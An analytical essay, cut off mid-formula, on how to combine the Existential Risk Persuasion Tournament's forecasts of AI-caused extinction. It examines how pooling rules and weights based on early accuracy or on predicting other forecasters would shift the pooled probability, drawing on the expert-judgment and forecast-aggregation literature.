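# Reweighting the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's AI extinction forecasts by early accuracy and by skill at predicting other forecasters

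## The tournament and its AI extinction forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to human survival. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, ran it from June to October 2022. FRI asked 169 participants how likely nuclear war, pathogens, artificial intelligence and other causes were to kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, by dates up to 2100. Some participants had a record of accurate forecasting, and others worked on one of the risks. By the end of the tournament, the median forecaster with such a record gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it a 3% chance.

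Combining the tournament's forecasts into a single number requires deciding how much weight to give each participant. One option is to weight everyone equally. Another is to give more weight to participants who were better at forecasting events whose outcomes are now known, or at predicting other participants' forecasts. Whether these skill-based weights deserve any trust depends a good deal on what FRI asked and whom it asked.

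### Who took part

FRI uses "superforecaster" to mean someone whom earlier research by Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate on short-run questions. Tetlock, of the University of Pennsylvania, is one of FRI's leaders. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, gave examples of these questions, such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether protests would break out in a given country. The superforecasters had earned the title over a year or two of such questions. There is little evidence that their accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to distant dates.

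The experts publish on nuclear weapons, biological threats, AI or related subjects, or work on them in industry. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements, according to a footnote in the tournament report that a reader quotes in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A domain expert is an expert answering a question in their own field, so the domain experts' median on AI questions includes only the AI experts' forecasts.

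The AI experts' level of expertise is open to dispute. Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes his account at length and takes it seriously. McCluskey says he saw only a small fraction of the participants, so his impression is evidence from only one team.

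The tournament almost certainly had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's overview of the AI results, written jointly with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as do other FRI posts. But the same overview lists answers from 88 superforecasters to the AI extinction question, which is impossible if there were only 80. Swapping the two figures keeps the total at 169 and means that only one superforecaster did not answer that question.

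Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which existential risk is a central concern. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to spend some 50 hours forecasting them, which would lower the expert median. He also said that three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the risks weren't real, which would raise the superforecaster median. He worried less about selection among the experts, since their forecasts resembled those in earlier expert surveys.

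### Four stages and two kinds of incentive

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

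Participants gave written reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and Karger estimates that they wrote more than five million words in total. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk. Each person also received a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions, on topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could volunteer to answer more.

In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and planned to pay between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. They also paid for persuasion, giving cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most helpful.

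A tournament can pay forecasters for accuracy when a question resolves soon, by comparing their forecasts with the outcome. This does not work for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Most participants will not live to collect, and if humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay them. Survival would also be very weak evidence about which forecast was better. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 0.38% gives survival a probability of 99.62%, and one who puts the risk at 3% gives survival 97%, so survival to 2100 would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.03.

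*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022), written shortly before the tournament, cited such slow feedback as a reason to supplement ordinary accuracy scores with tests of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments. FRI did this for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and FRI rewarded them for how close those predictions were. FRI calls this method reciprocal scoring.

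### The question and the medians

For the AI extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. FRI spent about six months on definitions for the tournament, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered outcomes ranging from annoyance to human extinction. The tournament's threshold is hard to meet. Astral Codex Ten points out that people in bunkers or on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, and that a pandemic might miss an isolated tribe. AI may have drawn the highest extinction forecasts because it could hunt down survivors.

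Hadshar gives these medians. The last column is plain division of one by the other.

| AI extinction by | Median of 88 superforecasters | Median of 29 domain experts | Experts' median as a multiple of superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' shrinks for later dates, while the gap in percentage points grows, from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the probability by the harm extinction would cause, because the experts' median for 2100 gives a result about eight times larger. The absolute values matter to someone who wants to keep the risk under 1%, because the superforecasters' median for 2100 is below that limit and the experts' is above it.

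The expert figure is also based on only 29 answers. The median is one person's answer, the fifteenth in order of size, so a handful of different recruits could have moved it.

Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical forecasts, about 0.004%, for extinction from non-human causes such as asteroids, which have a usable historical record. Karger takes this agreement to mean that experts do not simply give higher numbers to everything. It is some evidence that the gaps in the table do not come from experts handling small probabilities badly, but it leaves open whether experts inflate the danger of whatever they study. The large gaps appear on risks with no base rate.

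Disagreement about whether powerful AI will arrive doesn't fully explain the gap either. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or something equally transformative, exists by 2070. Among those who answered this later survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' median. The later survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, so the comparison is rough.

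### Few participants changed their minds

FRI had hoped that argument would bring the groups together. The peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that four months of discussion left neither side materially closer to the other's views. When FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

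One explanation is that people look for evidence that suits them, and do so more freely when no outcome will prove them wrong. Karger and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. The same pattern would also appear if the two camps sincerely expected similar things over the next few years but different things in the decades after that.

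Some participants who commented on FRI's announcement complained of slow written exchanges with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and of feedback that came more than a week late. McCluskey thought that the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. These complaints are plausible, but they cannot fully explain why participants persuaded each other so little. FRI later gathered 22 people with opposed views on AI risk, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on that subject alone. By Karger's account, they came to understand each other's arguments but still barely converged.

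Attrition also made agreement harder. A commenter on the announcement gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Each expert who left meant one fewer person arguing for the higher estimates in the mixed teams, and the experts who stayed may have differed from those who quit. One participant who had raised the issue thought attrition contributed to the deadlock but other causes were stronger.

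According to FRI's announcement, participants who gave higher probabilities for AI risks also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. A forecast of AI extinction therefore reflects both the person's beliefs about AI and their general view of how fragile the world is. This means that evidence about AI can resolve only part of the disagreement.

### Very small probabilities depend on how one asks

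A further problem with all of these numbers is that estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on the answer format. FRI also surveyed members of the public, asking some for the risk as a percentage and others for odds in the form "1 in so many". The odds format lowered the estimates by about six orders of magnitude, equivalent to going from 1 in 20 to 1 in 20 million.

Anchoring is the obvious possible explanation, since percentages may make people think of numbers from 1 to 99, while odds may make them think of lotteries. Readers of FRI's announcement disagreed about the cause. One blamed the format itself, while another thought that showing examples of very rare events with a question could have a larger effect. They agreed that someone should repeat the experiment.

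FRI did not test the effect on the tournament's participants. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to be weaker there, because most experts arrived with settled views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That is reasonable, but an effect much weaker than a factor of a million could still be large. If the odds format lowered the experts' answers by even a factor of ten, their 3% would become 0.3%, below the superforecasters' present median, so the change of format could matter as much as the entire disagreement between the groups.

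Outcomes are little help in judging the accuracy of very low forecasts. Suppose that forecasters estimate the probabilities of a set of events that each have a one-in-a-billion chance. Almost certainly none will happen, so a forecaster who said 1% and one who said one in a million will see the same result. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was very little research on whether people forecast accurately in this range.

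### Whom to believe

The main reason to trust the superforecasters is that they have repeatedly and publicly given good probabilities on questions whose outcomes are now known. However, they built that record in ordinary times and on ordinary politics, and the experts may have an advantage if only people who work closely with a fast-moving technology can understand it. Karger declined to choose between the groups. He also resisted settling on a figure in between, because the true risk could be far below 0.38% or far above 3%.

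But choosing between the groups is crude, because superforecasters differ among themselves and so do experts. The tournament also produced evidence about individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that outcomes were available for 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025, enough to give participants an accuracy score. Participants also predicted one another's forecasts, which provides a second score that doesn't require outcomes. The eightfold gap between the groups raises the question of whether either score can determine whom to believe about 2100.

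## How a performance weight changes a pooled probability

To reweight the forecasts by skill, an analyst chooses a measure of skill, converts each participant's score into a weight, picks a rule for combining the forecasts, and compares the result with what the same rule gives when everyone has equal weight. If the analyst changes the rule as well as the weights, the comparison can't show which change affected the estimate. Forecasts of AI extinction are so small and scattered that changing the rule alone can change the pooled probability substantially.

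### Three pooling rules

Suppose that n forecasters give probabilities p₁ to pₙ and that the analyst assigns them weights w₁ to wₙ, none of them negative. The weighted mean is

> (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights, this is the ordinary average.

To find the weighted median, the analyst sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds their weights in that order. The weighted median is the first forecast at which the running total reaches half of all the weight.

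The log-odds pool works with odds, p/(1 − p), so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. The analyst takes the natural logarithm of each forecaster's odds, finds the weighted mean L of those logarithms, and converts back:

> L = [w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))] / (w₁ + … + wₙ)
>
> pooled probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

The table pools the forecasts of three invented forecasters, who put a risk at 0.01%, 0.4% and 10%. It shows each pooled probability with equal weights, and again with the third forecaster counting three times as much as each of the others.

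| Pooling rule | Equal weights | Triple weight on the 10% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.47% | 6.08% |
| Median | 0.40% | 10% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.35% | 1.39% |

The highest forecast almost completely determines the mean. If the lowest forecaster switched from 0.01% to 0.4%, forty times as much, the mean would rise only from 3.47% to 3.60%. The log-odds pool would rise noticeably because it responds to ratios. Budescu and Chen (2014) note in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* that the geometric mean is generally lower than the arithmetic mean because it limits the influence of very high values. For small probabilities, the geometric mean and the log-odds pool are nearly the same.

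The best rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. Someone who thinks exactly one of the three is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10% already puts the overall risk above 3%. The log-odds pool makes more sense if all three are estimating the same quantity and each is wrong by some factor.

The log-odds pool also breaks down when a forecaster enters 0%. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single such forecast makes the pooled probability zero. In the XPT, superforecasters' initial answers on AI extinction by 2030 ranged from exactly 0 to 21.9%. An analyst has to replace the zeros with some small number, and the choice of number affects the result. In a pool of 117 people, replacing a single zero with one in a billion instead of one in a million lowers the pooled odds by about 6%. With ten zeros, it would lower them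 by almost half.

### A reference pool of 1.07%

The effect of a weight can be measured against an unweighted pool of the two group medians for AI extinction by 2100, 0.38% and 3%. Their odds are 0.00381 and 0.0309, and the natural logarithms of those odds are −5.57 and −3.48. The average of the logarithms is −4.52, which converts back to a probability of 1.07%. The arithmetic mean of the two medians is 1.69%.

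This reference pool weights the two groups equally, so each of the 29 AI experts counts about three times as much as each of the 88 superforecasters. Weighting the two medians by headcount across all 117 people instead gives 0.64%. An analyst who weights the groups equally has therefore made a judgment about expertise before looking at anyone's score, and that judgment changes the pooled probability by a factor of about 1.7.

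The reference pool also uses each group's median in place of its average log-odds. This approximation works well if log-odds are spread roughly symmetrically within each group, but less well if a few people gave extremely low answers.

### Weights matter only if they correlate with the forecasts

Write x for the forecasts on whatever scale the pooling rule averages, which means probabilities for the mean and log-odds for the log-odds pool. The weighted mean of x is the mean of w times x, divided by the mean of w. The covariance of w and x is, by definition,

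> Cov(w, x) = mean(wx) − mean(w) × mean(x)

Dividing both sides by mean(w) gives

> weighted mean of x − plain mean of x = Cov(w, x) / mean(w)

A covariance is the correlation r multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean is their coefficient of variation, a measure of how unequal they are. So

> shift in the pool = r × (coefficient of variation of the weights) × (standard deviation of the forecasts)

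This is algebra, and it holds for any set of forecasts and weights.

If the weights don't correlate with the forecasts, the pooled probability doesn't shift, even if the weights reflect real skill. When good forecasters have the same average forecast as bad ones, giving the good ones more weight leaves the average unchanged. Weighting improves accuracy over many questions because skilled forecasters lean towards the truth on each of them, upward on some and downward on others. For a single question about 2100, the shift depends only on how far skilled forecasters lean up or down on that question.

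To illustrate the size of the effect, this example assumes that the forecasts have a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, so a forecaster one standard deviation above the average gives odds about 20 times the average forecaster's. It also assumes that the weights have a coefficient of variation of 0.5, which would put most people between half and one and a half times the average weight. The last column applies the shift to the reference pool.

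| Correlation of weights with log-odds forecasts | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Reference pool becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.07% |
| 0.15 | +0.225 | 1.25 | 1.34% |
| −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.59% |

Even the largest of these shifts leaves the pooled probability between the two group medians. To move it to either median, the weights would have to multiply or divide the odds by about 2.8. On these assumptions, that requires a correlation of about 0.7, positive or negative, between forecasting skill and views about AI, which would be very strong. More unequal weights could produce the same shift with a weaker correlation, but the estimate would then depend on fewer people.

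In the actual tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so early accuracy belongs near the top row. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of AI risk.

The r in the formula is the correlation between weights and forecasts. A published correlation between scores and forecasts equals r only if the weights rise linearly with the scores. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the participants, is also a different quantity from r. The correlation also depends on whether forecasts are expressed as probabilities or log-odds. A few forecasters with answers above 20% can dominate a correlation calculated on probabilities but have much less influence on one calculated on log-odds, so weighting by a score could change the mean probability but not the log-odds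 pool, or the reverse.

### Medians and top groups follow different rules

The covariance result applies to pools that take a mean of some quantity, but a median can move even when the covariance is zero. Suppose five forecasters say 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 8.5%. The mean is 3% and the median is 2%. Tripling the weight of the forecaster who said 3% leaves the mean unchanged, because that forecast equals the mean, but raises the weighted median to 3%. The median can also stay the same when the covariance is large, for instance if the highest forecasts gain weight but not enough to move the halfway point of the total weight to the next forecast.

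This matters because FRI reports most of its results as medians. A difference in medians between accurate and inaccurate participants is informative, but it cannot replace r in the formula, and a zero correlation doesn't guarantee equal medians.

Keeping only the best-scoring quarter of forecasters is a severe form of weighting. It gives them a weight of one and everyone else zero, so the weights have a coefficient of variation of 1.73, more than three times the 0.5 in the table. If scores and log-odds forecasts follow a joint normal distribution, the top quarter's average log-odds differ from the overall average by 1.27 times the correlation between scores and log-odds times the standard deviation of the log-odds. With that standard deviation still at 3, a correlation of 0.15 would raise the reference pool to 1.89%, and one of −0.4 would lower it to 0.24%, below the superforecasters' median.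 With the gentler weights in the table, the same correlations give 1.34% and 0.59%.

A top group can also differ from the average when skill and probability are uncorrelated overall. If both the best and the worst forecasters gave low probabilities and mediocre ones gave high probabilities, the correlation could be zero while the top quarter's pooled probability was well below everyone else's. That gap could reflect a real pattern or luck, since a quarter of the 29 AI experts is only seven people.

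### What weighting has achieved on other questions

Researchers have tested performance weighting on questions whose answers they could check, and it has often helped, though how much depends heavily on the type of score.

The most established method is the classical model of Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment. Experts answer about ten "seed" questions from their own field as well as the client's questions (Cooke and Colson 2015, *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*). The analyst can look up the answers to the seed questions, but the experts don't know them. Each expert gives a range of values with stated probabilities. The analyst then scores the expert on calibration, which is whether the true values fall inside the ranges as often as the expert claimed, and on informativeness, which is how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores.

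Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that these weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them. These studies can rarely test weights on fresh questions, so Colson and Cooke also set weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the others. The experts did differ in accuracy, so weights could help. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that less than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, and that the weighted combination was more accurate and more informative than the equally weighted one.

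Budescu and Chen measured how much each person improved the crowd's average forecast by scoring it with and without that person. A person's contribution is the difference between the two scores, averaged over all the events that person forecast. Their contribution-weighted model drops everyone whose contribution is negative and weights the rest in proportion to their contributions.

Budescu and Chen tested the model on a website where volunteers forecast current events. Of 1,233 volunteers, 420 had forecast at least ten of the 104 events, and about 220 of those made positive contributions. For each event, Budescu and Chen calculated the weights from all the other events. They scored forecasts from 0 to 100, where someone who always said 50% would get 75.

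| Pool | Average score | Change in the distance from a perfect score, against the plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 88.26 | 28% closer |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 86.46 | 17% closer |
| Plain mean of the 420 | 83.73 | – |
| Weights from past accuracy, best 220 | 80.07 | 22% further |
| Weights from past accuracy, all 420 | 77.35 | 39% further |

The bottom two rows show that weighting people by their own past accuracy made the pool worse than not weighting at all. Budescu and Chen explain that forecasters tend to be right together and wrong together, so an individual accuracy score is often a poor guide to who knows something the others don't. Weighting by contribution favors people who were right when most of the crowd was wrong. Early accuracy in the XPT measures a participant's own forecasts, not their effect on the crowd, so it is closer to the individual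 accuracy score that made the pool worse here.

More than half of the gain came from choosing whom to include, and the rest came from weighting those people differently. The gain shrank to about 7% when Budescu and Chen used a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Many extinction forecasts are very close to zero, so this sensitivity to the scoring rule is a reason to distrust any single figure for how much weighting helps. In a test on 90 later events, the model beat the plain mean on 71, but it did worse than the mean on events about the economy.

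In a second study, they applied the method to professional forecasters in a European Central Bank survey. It improved inflation forecasts by about 7%, on the same measure. For economic growth, neither the method nor the plain mean did better than assigning equal probability to every outcome, and weighting can't add knowledge that the forecasters lack. Although inflation and growth are closely related, 41% of the forecasters made positive contributions on one but not the other. But among the volunteers, people who helped the crowd on military questions tended to help on politics and policy too.

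A simpler approach is to rank people by past performance and average the best few with equal weights. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft of work they later published, tried this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates from nearly 1,400 people and on about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators. They used each person's accumulated record to choose groups of between two and ten, and compared the errors with those of the average individual:

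- In the laboratory data, the whole crowd's average had 37% less error, the single best performer 25% less, and the small groups 42% less on average.
- In the economic data, the figures were 21%, 10% and 24%.

The small groups clearly beat the supposed best person, but their average lead over the whole crowd was too small to be sure of. Groups of about six or seven did beat the crowd. The draft's example of why one shouldn't bet on the best person is the economist Sung Won Sohn. He had the best record on a panel of about 50 in the second half of 2005, but in the next six months he ranked 34th for growth and 32nd for inflation.

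In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri found a similar result in fantasy soccer, where smaller groups that they identified in advance did better than the larger crowd.

Groups of five would be risky to use on the AI extinction question because people disagree about it so much. With a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds, the average of five people chosen without regard to their forecasts would typically miss the average of all 117 by a factor of nearly four in the odds. That error is larger than the gap between the reference pool and either group median. Averaging five economists doesn't create this problem when their inflation forecasts differ by only half a percentage point.

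### Why equal weights so often win

The best argument against weighting is that analysts don't know how skilled the forecasters are and must estimate it from a limited number of questions. Huang, Broomell and Golman explain in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* how errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than weighting improves it. Equal weights may be wrong, but they avoid these errors because they don't require an estimate of skill.

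The trouble is worst when forecasters make similar mistakes, as they usually do. Huang and colleagues give the formula for the ideal weights on two unbiased forecasters. If k is the typical size of the first one's errors divided by the typical size of the second one's, and c is the correlation between their errors, the weight on the first should be

> (1 − ck) / (1 + k² − 2ck)

Suppose the two forecasters are actually equally good (k = 1) and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Each should get a weight of 50%. If chance makes the first look 7% more precise, the formula gives that forecaster about 85%. If the first looks 10% more precise, the weights are 100% and 0%. At 20%, they are 140% and minus 40%.

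An analyst with 38 resolved questions would find it hard to avoid mistakes of this size. If errors are normally distributed with that correlation, the standard error of the ratio k is about 7% with 38 questions. Many XPT participants answered fewer than 38 of them, which makes the estimate less precise. The unweighted crowd is also hard to beat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of all XPT forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants on the resolved questions.

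Huang and colleagues propose a test for when to trust weights over the simple average. The analyst presumes that the simple average is better, finds the most plausible state of the world in which that is true, and asks how surprising the observed record would be in that world. If the record would be very surprising, the analyst can trust the weights. Otherwise, the analyst should stay with the simple average. In their simulations, the test led to fewer mistakes on small samples than cross-validation, the usual method of fitting weights on some questions and checking them on the rest.

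I think of this as the right reply, but only to part of the objection.

Even a track record long enough to show who is better at one kind of question may not show who is better at another. Budescu and Chen, citing earlier research, warn that pools weighted by performance on test questions tend to rely on a few individuals, which can backfire when the test questions differ from the questions of interest.

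A less drastic remedy than abandoning weights is to shrink the scores towards their average before using them:

> shrunken score = average score + λ × (score − average score)

Here λ is the reliability of the score, the share of the differences between participants' scores that comes from skill rather than luck. The scores stay the same when λ is 1, and shrink to a single shared value, giving everyone equal weight, when λ is 0. If the weights are proportional to the scores, shrinking the scores multiplies the weights' coefficient of variation by λ, and therefore multiplies the shift in the pool by λ too. With a reliability of 0.5, the correlation of −0.4 in the earlier table would move the reference pool to 0.80% instead of 0.59%.

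Unlike selecting a top group, shrinking keeps everyone in the pool, and it makes the weights only as unequal as the evidence supports. Luck also weakens the correlation between scores and forecasts, which shrinking cannot correct. If true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with the AI forecasts, a score with a reliability of 0.5 would have a correlation of only about 0.21 with them. True skill may therefore correlate with AI forecasts more strongly than a noisy score does.

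### The public data and The Unjournal's criticisms

FRI has made the tournament's raw forecasts public, including individual answers on extinction. Its publications give correlations and subgroup medians, so anyone who wants to weight each participant's forecast by their score has to calculate the pooled probability themselves. Weighting by early accuracy requires the forecasts and the outcomes of the resolved questions. Weighting by reciprocal score also requires each participant's predictions of the others' forecasts.

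The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, released two on the tournament report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) on 1 August. *Deep Analysis*, which compares the report with the later journal article, lists the evaluators' main criticisms. A language model wrote it at The Unjournal's request and nobody has verified it, so its details deserve some caution. By its account, the evaluators suggested sharing the data and criticized the report for confidence intervals that did not capture the uncertainty properly, for not measuring how far the forecasts depended on one another, for not carrying out statistical inference, and for using inappropriate aggregation methods.

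According to the same comparison, the journal article added a data availability statement and links to a replication package, but still reported essentially the same statistics, medians with bootstrapped confidence intervals. An analyst makes such an interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the participants and recording how much the median varies across them.

Dependence between forecasters is a serious problem for reweighting the pool. An ordinary bootstrap treats participants as independent, but they spent months arguing in teams, and many had read the same things beforehand. If the errors of every pair of forecasters had a correlation of only 0.3, 117 forecasters would provide about as much information as three or four independent ones. Resampling whole teams instead of individuals would account for some of this dependence, but not for the part that comes from having read the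 same things.

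## Weighting by accuracy on all questions resolved by mid-2025

The most direct measure of a forecaster's skill is accuracy on the tournament's own questions, some of which have now resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute on 2 September 2025, compared the 2022 forecasts with outcomes by mid-2025. It found no clear correlation between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk, so weighting by accuracy should leave the pooled estimate for AI extinction roughly unchanged. The strength of this conclusion depends on how noisy the scores are and how many people took part.

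### The 38 questions

The 38 resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other indicators of AI progress. They made up 22% of the tournament's 172 questions, as counted by the Forecasting Research Institute. One participant counted only 59. The institute probably counted each date separately, so the AI extinction question, which had three dates, would count as three.

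Two of the climate questions show how far off the forecasts could be. Both concern 2024.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected green technology to improve much faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and the superforecasters were further off.

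### Putting unlike questions on one scale

The superforecasters' median missed the hydrogen price by $3 and the carbon-capture figure by 0.31 million tonnes, and errors in different units can't be compared directly. Some questions are also harder than others, and participants answered different sets of them. An analyst has to account for these differences before calling one person more accurate than another.

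For a yes-or-no question, the analyst starts with a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does, and lower scores are better. Similar rules exist for forecasts of quantities, where the forecaster attaches probabilities to a range of values.

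FRI states its results in standard deviations. The usual way to get scores into that unit is to compare each answer with other people's answers to the same question:

> standardized score = (score − average score on that question) / standard deviation of scores on that question

The analyst then averages each person's standardized scores over the questions that person answered. Suppose Ana answers only an easy question, on which the average Brier score is 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and scores 0.05. Ben answers only a hard one, on which the average is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and scores 0.40. Ana's raw score is far better, but she is one standard deviation worse than the average on her question, while Ben is one standard deviation better than the average on his.

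Standardizing in this way keeps people from gaining by skipping hard questions, but it can't make up for the missing information. The effect of luck on an average score shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so it is about twice as large for someone with ten answers as for someone with forty. Statisticians can also fill in the missing answers with estimates, which makes people easier to compare if the estimates are good.

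The method exaggerates small differences between forecasts of very unlikely events. If nearly everyone gives an event a chance of 1% to 3% and it doesn't happen, the Brier scores run from 0.0001 to 0.0009. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation of these scores makes the differences between them as large as the differences on any other question. Someone who said 1% then looks clearly more skilled than someone who said 3%, even though both thought the event was very unlikely.

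Economists have long preferred to scale errors against a simple forecast. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, compared error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series. For fitting a method to a set of series, they recommended dividing each of its errors by the error of a "random walk" forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one, and taking the geometric mean of the ratios. A result below 1 means that the method beat the random walk. If the value doesn't change, however, the random walk's error is zero and the ratio is undefined. Hyndman, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, objects that many popular measures give infinite or undefined values in common situations like this. The paper proposes dividing instead by the random walk's average error over the past data, which is zero only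 if the series has never changed.

### Groups, the public and the crowd

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The table gives the main comparisons in FRI's study. The percentile for the public comes from FRI, and the other two are conversions that assume scores are normally distributed.

| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | Equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the |
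|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of XPT participants against the least accurate | 0.18 | 57th |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | −1.82 | 3rd |
| Median of all participants' forecasts against individuals | about +1 | 84th |

The gap of 0.18 was not statistically significant. With groups of 80 and 89 people, the standard error of the gap is about 0.15, so the true difference could be zero or nearly half a standard deviation. The gap FRI reported was also the widest among its groups, and the widest of several gaps tends to overstate the true difference.

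A gap this small gives almost no reason to favor one group's view of AI. Suppose the superforecasters and the AI experts are the two groups 0.18 apart, and an analyst sets weights that rise in proportion to accuracy, with a coefficient of variation of 0.5. The more accurate group would then get about 9% more weight than the other, which would move the reference pool from 1.07% to 1.13% if the AI experts were more accurate, or to 1.03% if the superforecasters were. Choosing whether to weight groups equally or by headcount, which has nothing to do with accuracy, changes the pool far more.

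The result also weakens the main reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38%, which was their better record, because they were no more accurate than the experts on these questions. Equal accuracy on hydrogen prices and benchmarks isn't evidence for the experts' 3% either.

The public landed at the 3rd percentile, which luck alone would not explain, so the scores do reflect large differences in ability or effort. It is less clear whether they reflect the much smaller differences among superforecasters and specialists, because selecting able people reduces the variation in skill but not the amount of luck.

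### Why simple rules did so well

FRI also scored two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all their forecasts did not beat the trend rule. It may have beaten the no-change rule, though FRI calls the evidence for this weak.

FRI's explanation is that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The arithmetic of the Brier score supports the first half of this. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

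> p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has a true chance of 2%, a perfectly informed forecaster who says 2% has an expected score of 0.0196. Always forecasting 0% has an expected score of 0.0200, which is only slightly worse. A forecaster who says 4% ties with this rule on average, and one who says 5% has an expected score of 0.0205, which is worse than the rule's even in the long run. Over a few questions, the rule does better still. If ten independent events each have a 2% chance, there is an 82% probability that none of them happens, in which case the rule beats everyone who gave any of them a chance above zero.

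Some scoring rules are harsher, such as the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% about something that then occurs. Under that rule, the no-change forecast would score extremely well until the first unexpected event, and no later success could then offset the penalty.

For slow-moving quantities, a person needs real information to improve on the trend. Let a be the amount by which a forecaster departs from the trend, and e the amount by which the outcome does. The forecaster's squared error is (e − a)² and the trend's is e², so on average

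> forecaster's squared error − trend's squared error = mean(a²) − 2 × mean(a × e)

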